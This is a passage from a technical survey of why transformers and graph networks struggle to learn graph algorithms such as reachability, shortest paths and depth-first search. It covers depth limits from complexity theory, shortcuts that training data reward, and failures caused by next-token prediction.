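In the four-node graph introduced earlier, the edge s→b has length 4, the edge a→t has length 5, and no edge joins s to t. The first doubling finds shorter paths from s to b (through a) and from a to t (through b), each of length 3, and a path of length 5 from s to t. The second doubling joins the edge s→a, of length 1, to the path of length 3 from a to t, which gives the correct answer of 4 that Bellman–Ford needed three rounds to reach.

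The saving grows with the length of the path. The reach goes from 1 edge to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, so six doublings reach as far as 64 rounds would. The method's name comes from the simpler problem of deciding whether a path exists, which can be solved by squaring the graph's adjacency matrix. This matrix has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, and 1s on the diagonal. Squaring it shows which nodes are within two edges of each other, squaring the result shows which are within four, and so on.

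Each round of doubling takes more work than a Bellman–Ford round. If the 64 edges form a line of 65 nodes, each round of doubling checks 65³ = 274,625 combinations of start, midpoint and end, while a Bellman–Ford round processes 64 edges. Total work rises from about 4,000 steps to 1.6 million. Doubling also combines pairs of nodes that no edge joins, which an ordinary graph network cannot do directly.

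### Sorting problems by the depth they need

Computational complexity theory studies which problems allow this kind of saving. It groups problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length n. Several classes are defined in terms of circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, and its size is the number of gates. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of n.

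| Class | What solves the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on | Adding up n numbers |
| NC1 | Circuits with two-input gates and depth proportional to log n | Evaluating a formula of ANDs and ORs |
| NL | A machine that may guess, with memory proportional to log n | Directed reachability |
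| LOGCFL | A translation, using memory proportional to log n, into context-free recognition | Context-free recognition |
| P | An ordinary program in polynomial time | Maximum flow |

Each class contains the ones above it. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) recounts the pair's earlier result that a transformer with a fixed number of layers belongs at the top, in TC0. Attention adds up contributions from all positions, and TC0 gates can add many numbers in a fixed depth, provided the numbers have only about log n digits. Stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth fixed. Widening the layers doesn't take the transformer beyond TC0 either, as long as the width grows only polynomially.

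Directed reachability is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from s to t along one-way edges. A machine with memory proportional to log n can solve it by holding the current node, guessing the next edge and counting its steps, and the answer is yes if some run of guesses arrives at t. Every problem in NL also translates into reachability, which makes it NL-complete. A machine with this much memory has only polynomially many memory states, so one can draw each state as a node and each possible step as an edge. The machine can then answer yes exactly when a path leads from the starting state to a "yes" state. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve reachability on graphs of every size, TC0 would therefore contain NL.

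The difficulty of parsing depends on the grammar. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognise the earlier example, a run of a's followed by equally many b's, by counting. The hardest context-free languages are complete for LOGCFL, but even these have circuits of depth proportional to log n if the gates may take any number of inputs. However, Merrill and Sabharwal note that recognition becomes P-complete when an arbitrary grammar is part of the input.

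Maximum flow is also P-complete when the capacities are written in binary, where a few digits can represent a very large number. P-complete problems are the problems in P that parallel computation is least likely to speed up much. The class NC contains the problems solvable by circuits of polynomial size and depth bounded by a power of log n, including reachability and recognition for a fixed context-free grammar. If maximum flow with binary capacities were in NC, all of P would be too. Fast randomised parallel algorithms exist for small capacities, so this argument is much weaker for a network that only receives small whole numbers.

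### Which separations are proved

The containments in the table are theorems, but the claims that the classes differ are conjectures. There is no known proof that TC0 is smaller than NL, or that NC is smaller than P. Impossibility results for transformers therefore usually include a condition such as "unless TC0 = NL".

Complexity theory advanced quickly in late 2026, but mostly without settling these questions. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that random choices add no power to computation with memory proportional to log n, according to *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists. Hoza's *NL = UL* (2026) shows that NL equals a version of itself in which at most one run of guesses may lead to "yes". Anthropic's proof in November that VP ≠ VNP separates two classes of polynomial families, but no two classes in the table. Computational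 Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ranks that proof as the year's most important result in the field so far.

Another October result calls for some caution about the conjectures. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that a standard NP-complete problem takes exponential time, and researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. Most theorists still expect the classes in the table to differ, but no one has proved that they do.

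### Letting depth grow with the input

If fixed depth is the obstacle, a little extra depth should remove it. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that it does for directed reachability. Their transformer has 17 initial layers, a block of two layers that it repeats ⌈log₂ n⌉ times for a graph of n nodes, and one final layer. The repeated block carries out one doubling. Its first layer marks each triple (i, k, j) for which known paths lead from i to k and from k to j, and its second marks the pair (i, j) if any k works. The total depth is

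18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉

By this formula, 32 layers, the depth of some small language models, are enough for graphs of 128 nodes, and 80 layers are enough for about 2.1 billion nodes. Merrill and Sabharwal call the second limit practically unbounded, but the construction also needs n³ blank padding tokens to hold the triples, so depth stops being the limiting factor long before graphs get that large. The padding takes about 2 million tokens for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

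They tested whether training finds such solutions on a related task, tracking the result of a long sequence of reshufflings of five objects. A fixed-depth transformer can do this for every length only if TC0 = NC1. They trained models on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 steps and recorded the longest prefix on which the best model of each size stayed at least 95% accurate. Their fits were

layers = 4.8 · log₂(length) − 15.8

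length = 7.2 · log₂(width) − 41.7

The first fit comes from models with 6 to 24 layers, and the second comes from six-layer models of different widths. Adding about five layers doubles the length a model can handle, whereas doubling the width adds only about seven steps. According to the fits, a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 can handle about 23 steps. Increasing the depth to 24 layers raises that to about 310, while increasing the width to 1,024 raises it to 30.

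This is good evidence that depth can be what limits a trained transformer. But the training data included sequences of every length in the test, so the experiment doesn't show that a deep enough model would stay correct on sequences longer than those in training.

### Depth and width for different graph tasks

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing a transformer to a set of computers with limited memory that exchange messages in rounds. Each round corresponds to a constant number of layers. Good algorithms already exist for such computers, so a transformer can find the connected components of a graph (the groups of nodes that paths join) with depth proportional to the logarithm of the diameter. The matching lower bound assumes that these computers need about log N rounds to tell one cycle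 of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes, which researchers believe but have not proved.

A follow-up paper, *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024), sorted common graph tasks by the depth and width sufficient to solve them. In the table, N is the total number of nodes and edges, and ε is any small positive number.

| Task | Depth | Width |
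|---|---|---|
| Counting nodes, finding a node's degree (its number of neighbours) | 1 layer | proportional to log N |
| Undirected connectivity | proportional to log N | about N^ε |
| Shortest path, directed reachability | proportional to log N | about N^(1/2 + ε) |

One of their lower bounds does not depend on a conjecture. If a single-layer transformer solves connectivity or shortest path, its width times its number of attention heads must grow almost in proportion to N. They left open whether padding tokens could replace the extra width for shortest paths and reachability. Merrill and Sabharwal's later construction uses padding in this way for reachability.

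Sanford and colleagues then trained networks on random graphs from GraphQA, a benchmark of questions about graphs. They compared several graph networks, a small transformer with 60 million parameters, and a fine-tuned language model with 11 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy after training on 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

| Task | Best graph network, 1,000 | 100,000 | Small transformer, 1,000 | 100,000 | Large model, 1,000 |
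|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node degree | 99.4% | 99.8% | 31.6% | 91.7% | 68.8% |
| Connectivity | 94.0% | 94.4% | 92.9% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Shortest path | 66.8% | 72.6% | 57.4% | 97.1% | 92.8% |

The graph networks' results on shortest paths fit the depth explanation. A hundred times more data barely helped them, while the small transformer overtook them by a wide margin. Sanford and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage to its ability to combine information from distant parts of a graph.

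The transformer's results fit this view less well. In theory, finding a node's degree takes one layer and connectivity takes more, yet the small transformer trained on 1,000 examples did far worse on node degree. The comparison favors connectivity, because it is a yes-or-no question on which even the weakest graph network scored 83.8%. But the graph network was almost perfect on node degree with the same 1,000 examples, so the task was not hard to learn for a network with the right structure.

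Sanford and colleagues' small transformer scored 97.1% on shortest paths with 100,000 examples, which is higher than their large model's score, so the small model had at first lacked data. These figures don't support their other suggestion, that shortest paths require a very large model because only the large one came close to a perfect score.

### A network that computes maximum flow exactly

For maximum flow one might suspect a more basic obstacle, that no network of reasonable size can compute the answer at all. Hertrich and Sering (2021), in *ReLU Neural Networks of Polynomial Size for Exact Maximum Flow Computation*, rule this out. For any directed graph with n nodes and m edges, they construct a network that takes the capacities as input and outputs the exact flow on every edge:

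depth = O(m²n²), total units = O(m²n²), width = O(1)

Here O(1) means the width stays below a fixed number for all graphs. The network is a very long, thin chain of ReLU units. On a graph with 16 nodes and 40 edges, m²n² is already about 410,000.

Hertrich and Sering devised a new maximum-flow algorithm because they could not directly convert a textbook one such as Edmonds–Karp into a ReLU network. The network's output changes continuously with its input, but the intermediate flows in Edmonds–Karp do not. If an edge's capacity rises from zero to a tiny positive amount, the algorithm may choose a different augmenting path, and its flow after the first round can be completely different. The final maximum flow can still depend continuously on the capacities, and the new algorithm computes it using only sums, multiples and maxima, without branching. Computing the length of a shortest path did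 not require a new algorithm, because Bellman–Ford already consists of sums and minima.

The weights exist, but the construction doesn't show that training would find them. Each network also works for only one graph, with the capacities as its only input. A network of polynomial size probably has to be deep. Hertrich and Sering point out that any piecewise linear function, including maximum flow, has a ReLU network of logarithmic depth if the network can be enormous. But a network of polynomial size whose depth is bounded by a power of log n would, under mild conditions, put maximum flow in NC and so make NC equal to P.

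### Whether shallow algorithms are easier to learn

Depth limits what a network can express, and Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) propose in *Mind The Gap* that it also affects what the network learns in training. Their NC-learnability hypothesis is that gradient descent works best on shallow parallel algorithms (those in NC), even when the network can express a sequential one.

The researchers test this view by neural compilation, translating an algorithm directly into a network's weights without any training. The compiled network executes the algorithm exactly, which proves that a solution exists and lets them compare it with the trained network. They compiled Bellman–Ford, breadth-first search and depth-first search into graph networks that aggregate by attention. Their main evidence is that breadth-first search, which expands in all directions at once, was easier to train than depth-first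 search, even after they controlled for the length and complexity of the algorithms' traces. Theorists conjecture that depth-first search is not in NC, the class of problems that can be solved efficiently in parallel. The *MINAR* network trained on seven algorithms also did far worse on depth-first search than on Bellman–Ford.

Saldyt and Kambhampati call the hypothesis preliminary, and their comparison doesn't rule out other causes. Depth-first search has to record the whole route back to the start, which is awkward for a network that stores everything in separate node vectors, and they acknowledge that this may be part of the difficulty. NC is also a class of problems, not of algorithms. The shortest-path problem is in NC because of repeated squaring, but Bellman–Ford can take a round for every edge of a path. A hypothesis about which procedures training finds needs a measure of each procedure's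 depth, which NC membership doesn't provide.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) proves that training can find depth-first search under the right conditions. The transformer it studies writes out its search one node at a time, so at each step it only has to move to an unvisited neighbour or, if there is none, go back. One attention head in the second layer scores the neighbours and cancels those already in the written trace, and another gives a lower score to the node the search should return to.

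Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers can do this with vectors whose length is proportional to the number of nodes N. A single layer needs far more capacity, because the product of its number of heads, width and numerical precision must grow as N². A network with k ≥ 3 layers can also look ahead, checking whether a neighbour leads to the target within a total of 1 + 2^(k−3) edges. With nine layers, it can check 65 edges ahead. Each added layer doubles the 2^(k−3) term, as in repeated squaring.

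They then prove that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, learns the two-layer search. The training data consist of one small graph under every renaming of its nodes, and the error goes to zero on all directed graphs with N nodes. In their experiment with 16 nodes, the network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

The proof depends on a favorable setup, in which Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer and part of the second, start the remaining weights from special values and choose the training graph to suit the proof. The vectors also have a separate slot for every node, so the guarantee covers new graphs of the same size but no larger ones. Within those limits, the result is evidence against a simple reading of the NC hypothesis. Each step of a sequential search can be shallow, and a network that writes out every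 step needs only enough layers for one step.

### Failures on small graphs

Complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For inputs up to any fixed size, a large enough circuit of fixed depth can contain all the answers, so membership in TC0 does not rule out solving any problem on graphs of 64 nodes. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) gives a limit that does apply to particular sizes. A simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs of diameter up to 3^L, which is 81 for four layers. A transformer of ordinary depth that fails on a few dozen nodes is therefore probably not failing only because it has too few layers.

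The complexity classes also describe the worst case. Reachability is hard for a shallow network because some graphs contain long paths, but many test graphs don't. In the 2019 random graphs, path lengths hardly increased with graph size, so a network that loses accuracy on larger graphs must have some other problem, such as an aggregation function that depends on the number of neighbours.

The CLRS benchmark is an even clearer counterexample. The number of hints sets the number of rounds, so a network running on 64 items gets more rounds whenever the algorithm takes more steps. The best kind of network still did far worse on 64 items than at the training size. Although it had enough rounds, its computation in each round was not accurate enough on larger inputs.

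Depth explains a narrower set of failures, those in which the task requires more sequential steps than a fixed number of layers can perform. Researchers can identify these failures by varying path length and graph size separately. If depth is the cause, accuracy should fall once paths pass a certain length, whatever the number of nodes, and adding layers should raise that length, as it did in Merrill and Sabharwal's reshuffling task. Trained looped transformers, which repeat their layers, can be used to test the second prediction directly.

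## Third view: the training data reward shortcuts

A network with enough layers to solve a problem may still not learn the algorithm that solves it. Training only reduces the error on the training examples, so if a simple rule gets those examples right, learning the algorithm would not reduce the error further. On this view, a suitable network would learn the algorithm if every simpler rule failed on its training data.

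### Guessing from the number of edges

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues found such a rule in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024). They trained a transformer to decide whether a directed path leads from one node to another in random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges. Half of the pairs had no path, and the rest were one to four edges apart. On new graphs of the same kind, the transformer classified about 80% of pairs correctly, including every connected pair but only about 60% of the unconnected ones.

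No path can leave a node without outgoing edges or arrive at a node without incoming ones. Answering "not connected" in those two cases and "connected" otherwise is correct about 82% of the time on these graphs. The transformer seems to have learned something close to this rule, because nearly all its "not connected" answers were for those two cases. The researchers then tested it on graphs made entirely of cycles, where every node has one edge in and one edge out. It answered "connected" every time and scored 50%, even when the nodes were at most two edges apart.

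Undirected random graphs allow a similar guess, because they often have one large connected component. If 18 of a graph's 20 nodes are in one component, at least 153 of the 190 pairs are connected, so always answering "connected" is right for at least 80% of pairs. Nodes with many neighbours are especially likely to be in the large component, so counting neighbours improves the guess.

### Balancing the training graphs

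Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tried to remove such clues. They gave transformers a directed graph without cycles, a start node and a goal, and asked for the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a network must search to tell the right first move from the wrong ones. If the goal is nine edges away but every other branch ends after two, the lookahead is 2, because searching two steps is enough to rule out the other branches.

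They compared three sources of training graphs. In the "naïve" source, which draws edges at random, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2 and almost never above 6. In the "star" source, several chains of equal length run outwards from the start node. The researchers built the "balanced" source to make every lookahead equally common and to hide the clues:

- One chain of L edges leads from the start to the goal, and the other chains from the start are at least as long, so the goal's branch doesn't stand out by its length.
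- Another chain often leads into the start node, which would otherwise be the only node without incoming edges.
- Extra nodes with random edges give some nodes many neighbours, so that edge counts are less informative.

They trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes. The network trained on naïve graphs did badly at larger lookaheads, including 5, which was rare in its training data. The network trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs and less well on naïve ones. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on new examples from all three sources.

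Saparov and colleagues then looked for the algorithm inside the trained networks. They changed individual attention weights, recorded which changes affected the answer, and tested what information each important connection used. On almost all examples, the networks trained on balanced graphs used an algorithm the researchers call path merging. Each node's vector stores a set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges sets. For example, if node 1 can reach node 3 and node 3 can reach node 5, the next layer records that node 1 can reach node 5. Merging the largest available sets doubles the reach with each layer, as in repeated squaring. The same analysis did not find the algorithm in an untrained network.

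The trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than their training graphs required, so larger merges would not have reduced the training error. The researchers use this to explain why a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14 but nothing longer, even though balanced data had taught it a real search procedure.

### Training on graphs within the network's reach

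*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, the paper behind the 3^L limit, explains how training data can favor a shortcut even when the network can express the algorithm. Ye, Fu, Jia and Sharan gave two-layer transformers the adjacency matrix of a 20-node undirected graph and asked which pairs of nodes are connected. After training on a billion random graphs, the networks got every pair right on almost all new random graphs. But they got almost no graph entirely right when the graphs consisted of two separate ten-node chains or two separate groups of ten fully linked nodes. Adding layers and searching widely over training settings didn't help.

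Two layers should be enough for these chains, whose longest path has nine edges. In the simplified transformer that the researchers analyse, each layer can multiply three copies of what it has already computed. If M is the adjacency matrix with 1s on the diagonal, one layer can turn M^k into

M^k · M^k · M^k = M^(3k)

As in repeated squaring, the positive entries of M^k mark the pairs of nodes at most k edges apart. The network starts with M, so it has M³ after one layer, M⁹ after two and M^(3^L) after L layers. Ye and colleagues also prove that no choice of non-negative weights is correct on all sufficiently large graphs of diameter 3^L + 1. In their experiments, two-layer networks were over 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances.

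If a network with non-negative weights treats all node names alike, its weights in each layer must have the form

W = P ⊗ I + Q ⊗ J

Here P and Q are small matrices of learned numbers, I is the identity matrix, and J is a matrix of all 1s. The ⊗ means that each number in P or Q multiplies a whole copy of I or J. The I part combines information along the graph's edges and computes the powers of M. The J part adds up information over all nodes regardless of the edges, so it can only use statistics such as how many neighbours each node has. It gives a high score to any two nodes with many neighbours, even if they are in separate groups.

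Early in training, both parts grow, because both raise the scores of nearby connected pairs. The training data then determine which part dominates. When a graph has unconnected nodes with many neighbours, the J part wrongly scores them as connected, so training weakens it. When a graph has connected nodes more than 3^L edges apart, the I part can't detect the connection. Only the J part can raise the scores of these pairs, so the hardest training examples strengthen it and teach the network to guess whether nodes are connected from their neighbour counts.

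To fix this, the researchers trained only on graphs whose diameter is at most 3^L. With this restriction, the I part came to make up nearly all of a one-layer network's weights. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained only on graphs of diameter 9 or less succeeded on the two chains and did better on the two fully linked groups. Including a few graphs over the limit did no harm.

Training graphs can also be too easy. A one-layer network has a diameter limit of 3. When its training graphs had diameters of at most 2, it learned to handle short chains but not longer ones. When they had diameters of up to 4, it struggled with both. A maximum of 3 gave the best results overall.

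This is good evidence that training data can determine whether the network learns an algorithm or a shortcut, since only the training graphs changed. But changing the graphs doesn't extend the network's reach, and it requires knowing that reach in advance. The proof also assumes that the weights are non-negative and already have the two-part form, although the experiments imposed neither condition.

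### What the training questions leave out

A rule can be correct on every training and test question without being a search algorithm. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs But Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained each network on a single graph. Each example consists of two nodes and a label for whether a path leads from the first to the second. The graph itself never appears in the input, so the network has to store it in its weights.

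Four-layer transformers became good at telling whether a path leads from one node to another when the graph was a low-dimensional grid. In a two-dimensional grid, every node has two coordinates, and each edge raises one of them by 1. A path leads from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate falls, so (1, 2) leads to (3, 2) but not to (3, 1). The network only has to learn each node's coordinates and compare them. Larger models did better on grids, and grids with more dimensions were harder to learn.

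The transformers performed poorly when the researchers divided 100 nodes into ten separate chains. A single coordinate isn't enough for several chains, because the network must also identify which chain each node is in. Graphs with more nodes in the same ten chains were easier to learn, perhaps because a longer chain supplies more examples of nodes that belong together. Larger models didn't bring a comparable improvement. Success on the grids therefore shows that a transformer can learn a useful description of one graph, but not that it could search a new one.

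The student project *Off-Distribution Generalization of Transformers for Shortest Paths*, by Wang, Westover and Zhao, investigated what a network learns about distances that it is never asked for in training. The students first wrote exact weights by hand for a transformer that computes the distance from node 1 to node 2. For each node, every layer extends the set of reachable nodes by one step. The mean squared error was below 0.000001. When the students disturbed some of the weights, ordinary training brought the error back down, so gradient descent can find a good solution if it starts close to one.

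They then trained an 11-layer transformer, starting from random weights instead of the handwritten solution. They trained it on 314 million examples of the distance from node 1 to node 2 in graphs of 3 to 15 nodes, and its error fell to 0.0016. The network improved in jumps, first learning to recognise nodes one edge apart by checking whether the edge appears in the input, and only later learning distances of two and three.

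Next, the students briefly trained this network to give the distance from node 1 to other nodes on a shortest path to node 2, using graphs of at most 7 nodes. They tested it on several kinds of target:

| Target node | Graph size | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| On the path, numbered 3–7 | 3–15 nodes | 0.10 |
| On the path, any number | 3–15 nodes | 0.15 |
| Anywhere, numbered 3–7 | 3–15 nodes | 47 |
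| Anywhere | 3–7 nodes | 61 |
| Anywhere, any number | 3–15 nodes | 73 |

An error of 73 means the answers were typically off by more than eight steps. The handwritten network tracks what every node can reach, so it should need only a small change to give the distance to a different target. The trained network had probably learned something narrower. Wang and colleagues had not expected it to work for arbitrary targets, because neither stage of training required distances to nodes off the path. The comparison is imperfect because an arbitrary target may be unreachable, in which case the correct answer is the number of nodes in the graph, and the second stage of training contained no such cases.

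### Larger graphs and written-out searches

The evidence that better data helps is weaker for larger graphs, even balanced ones. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on balanced graphs of increasing size. For each size, they did 14 runs from different random starting points, with 236 million examples per run. They counted a run as successful if its training accuracy reached 99.5%. The share of successful runs fell towards zero as the graphs grew. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) interprets these results as a success rate below 20% for graphs of more than 40 nodes.

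Increasing model size did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached a mediocre solution sooner, but model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to reach the full solution. A newer position encoding gave similar results.

Writing out the search also had limited benefit. The researchers trained three-layer transformers to predict the next node in a depth-first search, given the graph and the nodes already visited. The networks could learn this at every graph size tested, but larger graphs made it harder. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation. In another version, the network first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited neighbour and then names that neighbour. This was also harder on larger graphs, and larger models didn't help on graphs of up to 45 nodes.

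*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) suggests a reason. Before going back from a node, a depth-first search must confirm that it has visited all the node's neighbours, and the evidence may be scattered across the written trace. Small errors in retrieving it add up. If each check were 99% reliable, all 20 checks for a node with 20 neighbours would succeed only 82% of the time. Transformers learned breadth-first search reliably, because its written queue shows which node comes next.

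Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer network can learn depth-first search, and their network avoids this difficulty. Its second layer adds and subtracts contributions directly, instead of averaging them as ordinary attention does, so it can cancel all the visited neighbours at once. Even with this design and training data chosen for the proof, the network needed about 500 times as much training to handle nodes with an edge back to the node the search had come from as it needed for all the others.

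### Problems without local clues

Removing shortcuts may make a problem harder to learn. Abbe and colleagues illustrate this with a graph that is either one cycle of 2n nodes or two cycles of n nodes. The network must predict whether two marked nodes are connected. In the single cycle, the marked nodes are n edges apart. In the two-cycle graph, they are in different cycles. Every node has the same number of edges in both cases, so the degree rule can't distinguish them.

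Small parts of the graph don't help either, because any n − 1 edges form one or more separate paths, with the same probabilities whichever graph they come from. The researchers define a task's globality as the smallest number of input symbols that, together with a count of how often each symbol occurs, carries a usable amount of information about the answer. For the cycle task, it is at least n.

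They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance only if the globality stays below a fixed number as the inputs grow. For a variant of the task with either one cycle of 3n nodes or three cycles of n nodes, they prove, under certain technical assumptions, that gradient descent on a transformer of polynomial size fails. In their experiments, a transformer with 10 million parameters could not learn the original task at n = 7, a graph of 14 nodes, within 100,000 training steps. The time needed to learn the task also rose steeply with n for models with 25 million and 85 million parameters.

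Removing shortcuts is probably not enough, because the local clues that let a network guess also give gradient descent something to improve on at the start. If no small part of the input is related to the answer, small changes to the weights hardly affect the error, so the gradient gives little guidance on how to change them.

Adding easier examples that have no shortcuts to the training data can still help. When Abbe and colleagues mixed cycle tasks of sizes 2 to 7, the network learned the small ones first and began to improve on size 7 within 30,000 steps. Training on one size at a time, in order of difficulty, was even faster, but the network forgot the smaller sizes.

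Writing out the path also made the cycle task easy, because choosing each next node requires only a few symbols from the input and the trace. But a network trained on 6-step paths failed on 12-step paths, even though the graphs still had 24 nodes, because it had come to depend on the length of its training traces. It generalised once the researchers hid all but the latest step, which forced it to learn a single step that it could repeat.

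### Whether better data are enough

The 3^L result doesn't explain why networks fail on larger balanced graphs. If each layer doubles the reach, eight layers can cover 256 edges, and no path in a 41-node graph has more than 40. All the graphs were therefore within the network's capacity, and Saparov and colleagues had deliberately made the obvious shortcuts unhelpful. The two studies also differ in several ways that affect how hard the task is to learn:

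| | Saparov and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | Directed, no cycles | Undirected |
| Number of nodes | Up to 41 in the main test, up to 31 when varying model size | 8, 20, 24 or 64 |
| Input | Edges in random order | Adjacency matrix, one row per node |
| Answer | Next node on a path | Whether each pair is connected |
| Layers | 6 or 8 | 1 to 3 |
| Training examples | 883 million or 236 million | 1 billion for networks with 2 or 3 layers |

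An adjacency matrix gives the network each node's neighbours directly, whereas a network given a shuffled list of edges must first work them out. The connectivity task also gives far more feedback. A 20-node graph has 190 pairs of nodes, so a billion graphs provide 190 billion answers, over 200 times the 883 million examples in the search study. Many of these answers concern nearby nodes, which gives the network easy cases to start with. The input format and the extra feedback may therefore explain the good results of Ye and colleagues as much as the choice of graphs does.

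The search failures also show only that success becomes unlikely within a fixed amount of training, not that it is impossible. The six-layer network that learned to search 41-node graphs had 3.7 times as many examples as the runs that mostly failed at about that size. *Supervision Adulteration* adds that balanced graphs are closely related to the star-shaped graphs of another search task, which is difficult partly for reasons specific to it.

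Networks can also differ in whether they use a shortcut available in the data. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained five versions of one four-layer transformer to decide which of two candidate nodes is reachable from a given node. The shortcut is that the correct candidate in their graphs tends to have fewer incoming edges. One version answered directly, one wrote out the path first, and one processed six blank tokens before answering. The other two fed their final vector back in as the next input for six steps.

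All five versions were trained on paths of 3 to 6 edges. On paths of 7 to 12 edges, the two versions that fed their vectors back in were the most accurate, and the version that wrote out the path was the least accurate. Cheng and Zhang then moved one or two edges so that the wrong candidate had fewer incoming edges, without changing the correct path. This change strongly affected the direct-answer and blank-token versions but affected the two with feedback much less. The version that wrote out the path relied on a different clue, the number of edges at the first nodes it could move to.

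The same data therefore led some networks to learn a shortcut and others to learn something closer to a search. This is evidence against the claim that data alone determine what a network learns, and it suggests that researchers don't always have to remove every shortcut. Removing them all would be difficult anyway, because researchers can only balance the clues they have thought of. Even a large test on bigger graphs did not expose the *MINAR* network's shortcut of inferring reachability from its distance estimate.

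*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) uses a stricter control, in which the wrong candidate is the matching node in an exact copy of the graph. The two candidates have the same depth and the same numbers of incoming and outgoing edges, so a model cannot use any of these to tell which is correct.

The evidence supports a weaker version of this view. Poor data can make a capable network learn a shortcut, and better data can sometimes prevent it, but training may still fail to find the algorithm even when the shortcuts are gone. The two main studies also do not show that better data make networks generalise to larger graphs. Ye and colleagues tested their repaired transformers on differently shaped graphs with the same number of nodes, and Saparov and colleagues tested longer searches within the same maximum graph size.

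## Fourth view: answers are produced one token at a time

Saparov and colleagues had their transformers predict only the next node on a path. To give a whole route, a network has to produce one node after another, as a language model produces text. According to the fourth view, this process leads to failures for two separate reasons. The first is that training rewards a network for continuing a correct path but does little to teach it how to choose one. The second is that a network in use has to continue from its own output, so one early mistake can ruin the rest of the route.

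### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, illustrate the training argument with a graph in which d separate arms of equal length leave a start node. The network reads the graph's edges in random order, followed by the start and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. It must then write out the path between them. For example, three arms could leave node 1:

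- 1→6→3→9
- 1→4→8→5
- 1→7→2→10

If the goal is 5, the answer is 1, 4, 8, 5. The path is easy to find by working backwards from 5, because only 8 leads to 5, only 4 leads to 8, and only 1 leads to 4.

Language models usually learn by teacher forcing. The model predicts each token (a unit of text, here the name of a node) from the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. On this example, teacher forcing sets three prediction tasks after the start node:

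| Node to predict | Correct nodes already supplied | Simplest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Trace the path back from the goal, because three edges leave node 1 |
| 8 | 1, 4 | Copy the end of the only edge that leaves node 4 |
| 5 | 1, 4, 8 | Copy the end of the only edge that leaves node 8 |

Copying from the edge list is easy, so the network learns it quickly. After that, the later nodes add almost nothing to the training error, and only the error on the first node still trains the network to trace the path back. Tracing back takes several operations, and if any of them is wrong, the predicted node is no better than a guess, so getting only some of them right doesn't reduce the error. If the network must combine l operations and has C candidates for each, there are C^l combinations to search. Ten candidates and five operations give 100,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that,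 under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from the first node alone grows at this exponential rate.

Transformers and Mamba, a recurrent network, perfectly fitted a training set of 200,000 graphs of a fixed shape. On new graphs of the same shape with d arms, their accuracy was about 1/d, which is 50% for two arms and 20% for five. The new graphs differed from the training graphs only in their node names and edge order, so the networks failed within the training distribution.

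Two further experiments support this account. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the networks a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as the first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it contained the goal. Even small networks learned the task by teacher forcing when they had to write the path backwards from the goal, because they could then produce every step by copying.

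The researchers also replaced the correct earlier nodes with blank tokens during training, which made copying impossible. Most networks then couldn't even fit the training data. But on some of the easier graphs, networks learned the whole task, starting with the nodes closest to the goal.

### When ordinary training succeeds

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, first tested whether learning to copy directly interferes with learning the first node after the start. A transformer trained to predict only that node, with nothing to copy, also failed. This fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's view that the model fails because it loses useful feedback from the later nodes, but it doesn't explain why the first node is so hard to learn by itself.

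The way the input presents the graph is part of the explanation. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges together and put the question before the graph, every run succeeded with two to five arms. This version is much easier because the network can find the goal in the list and jump back a fixed number of positions. When the edges are fully shuffled, a standard language model also needs different rules for joining two edges depending on which comes first, because each position has access only to earlier positions. Frydenlund proved that such a model can still express a solution, but no run found one.

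A transformer in which every position can read from every other did much better. Frydenlund added layers to it and trained it on batches that paired the same graph with different goals. At least 91% of runs then succeeded for each number of arms from two to five. These results suggest that the architecture of standard language models contributes to the failure, along with their training objective.

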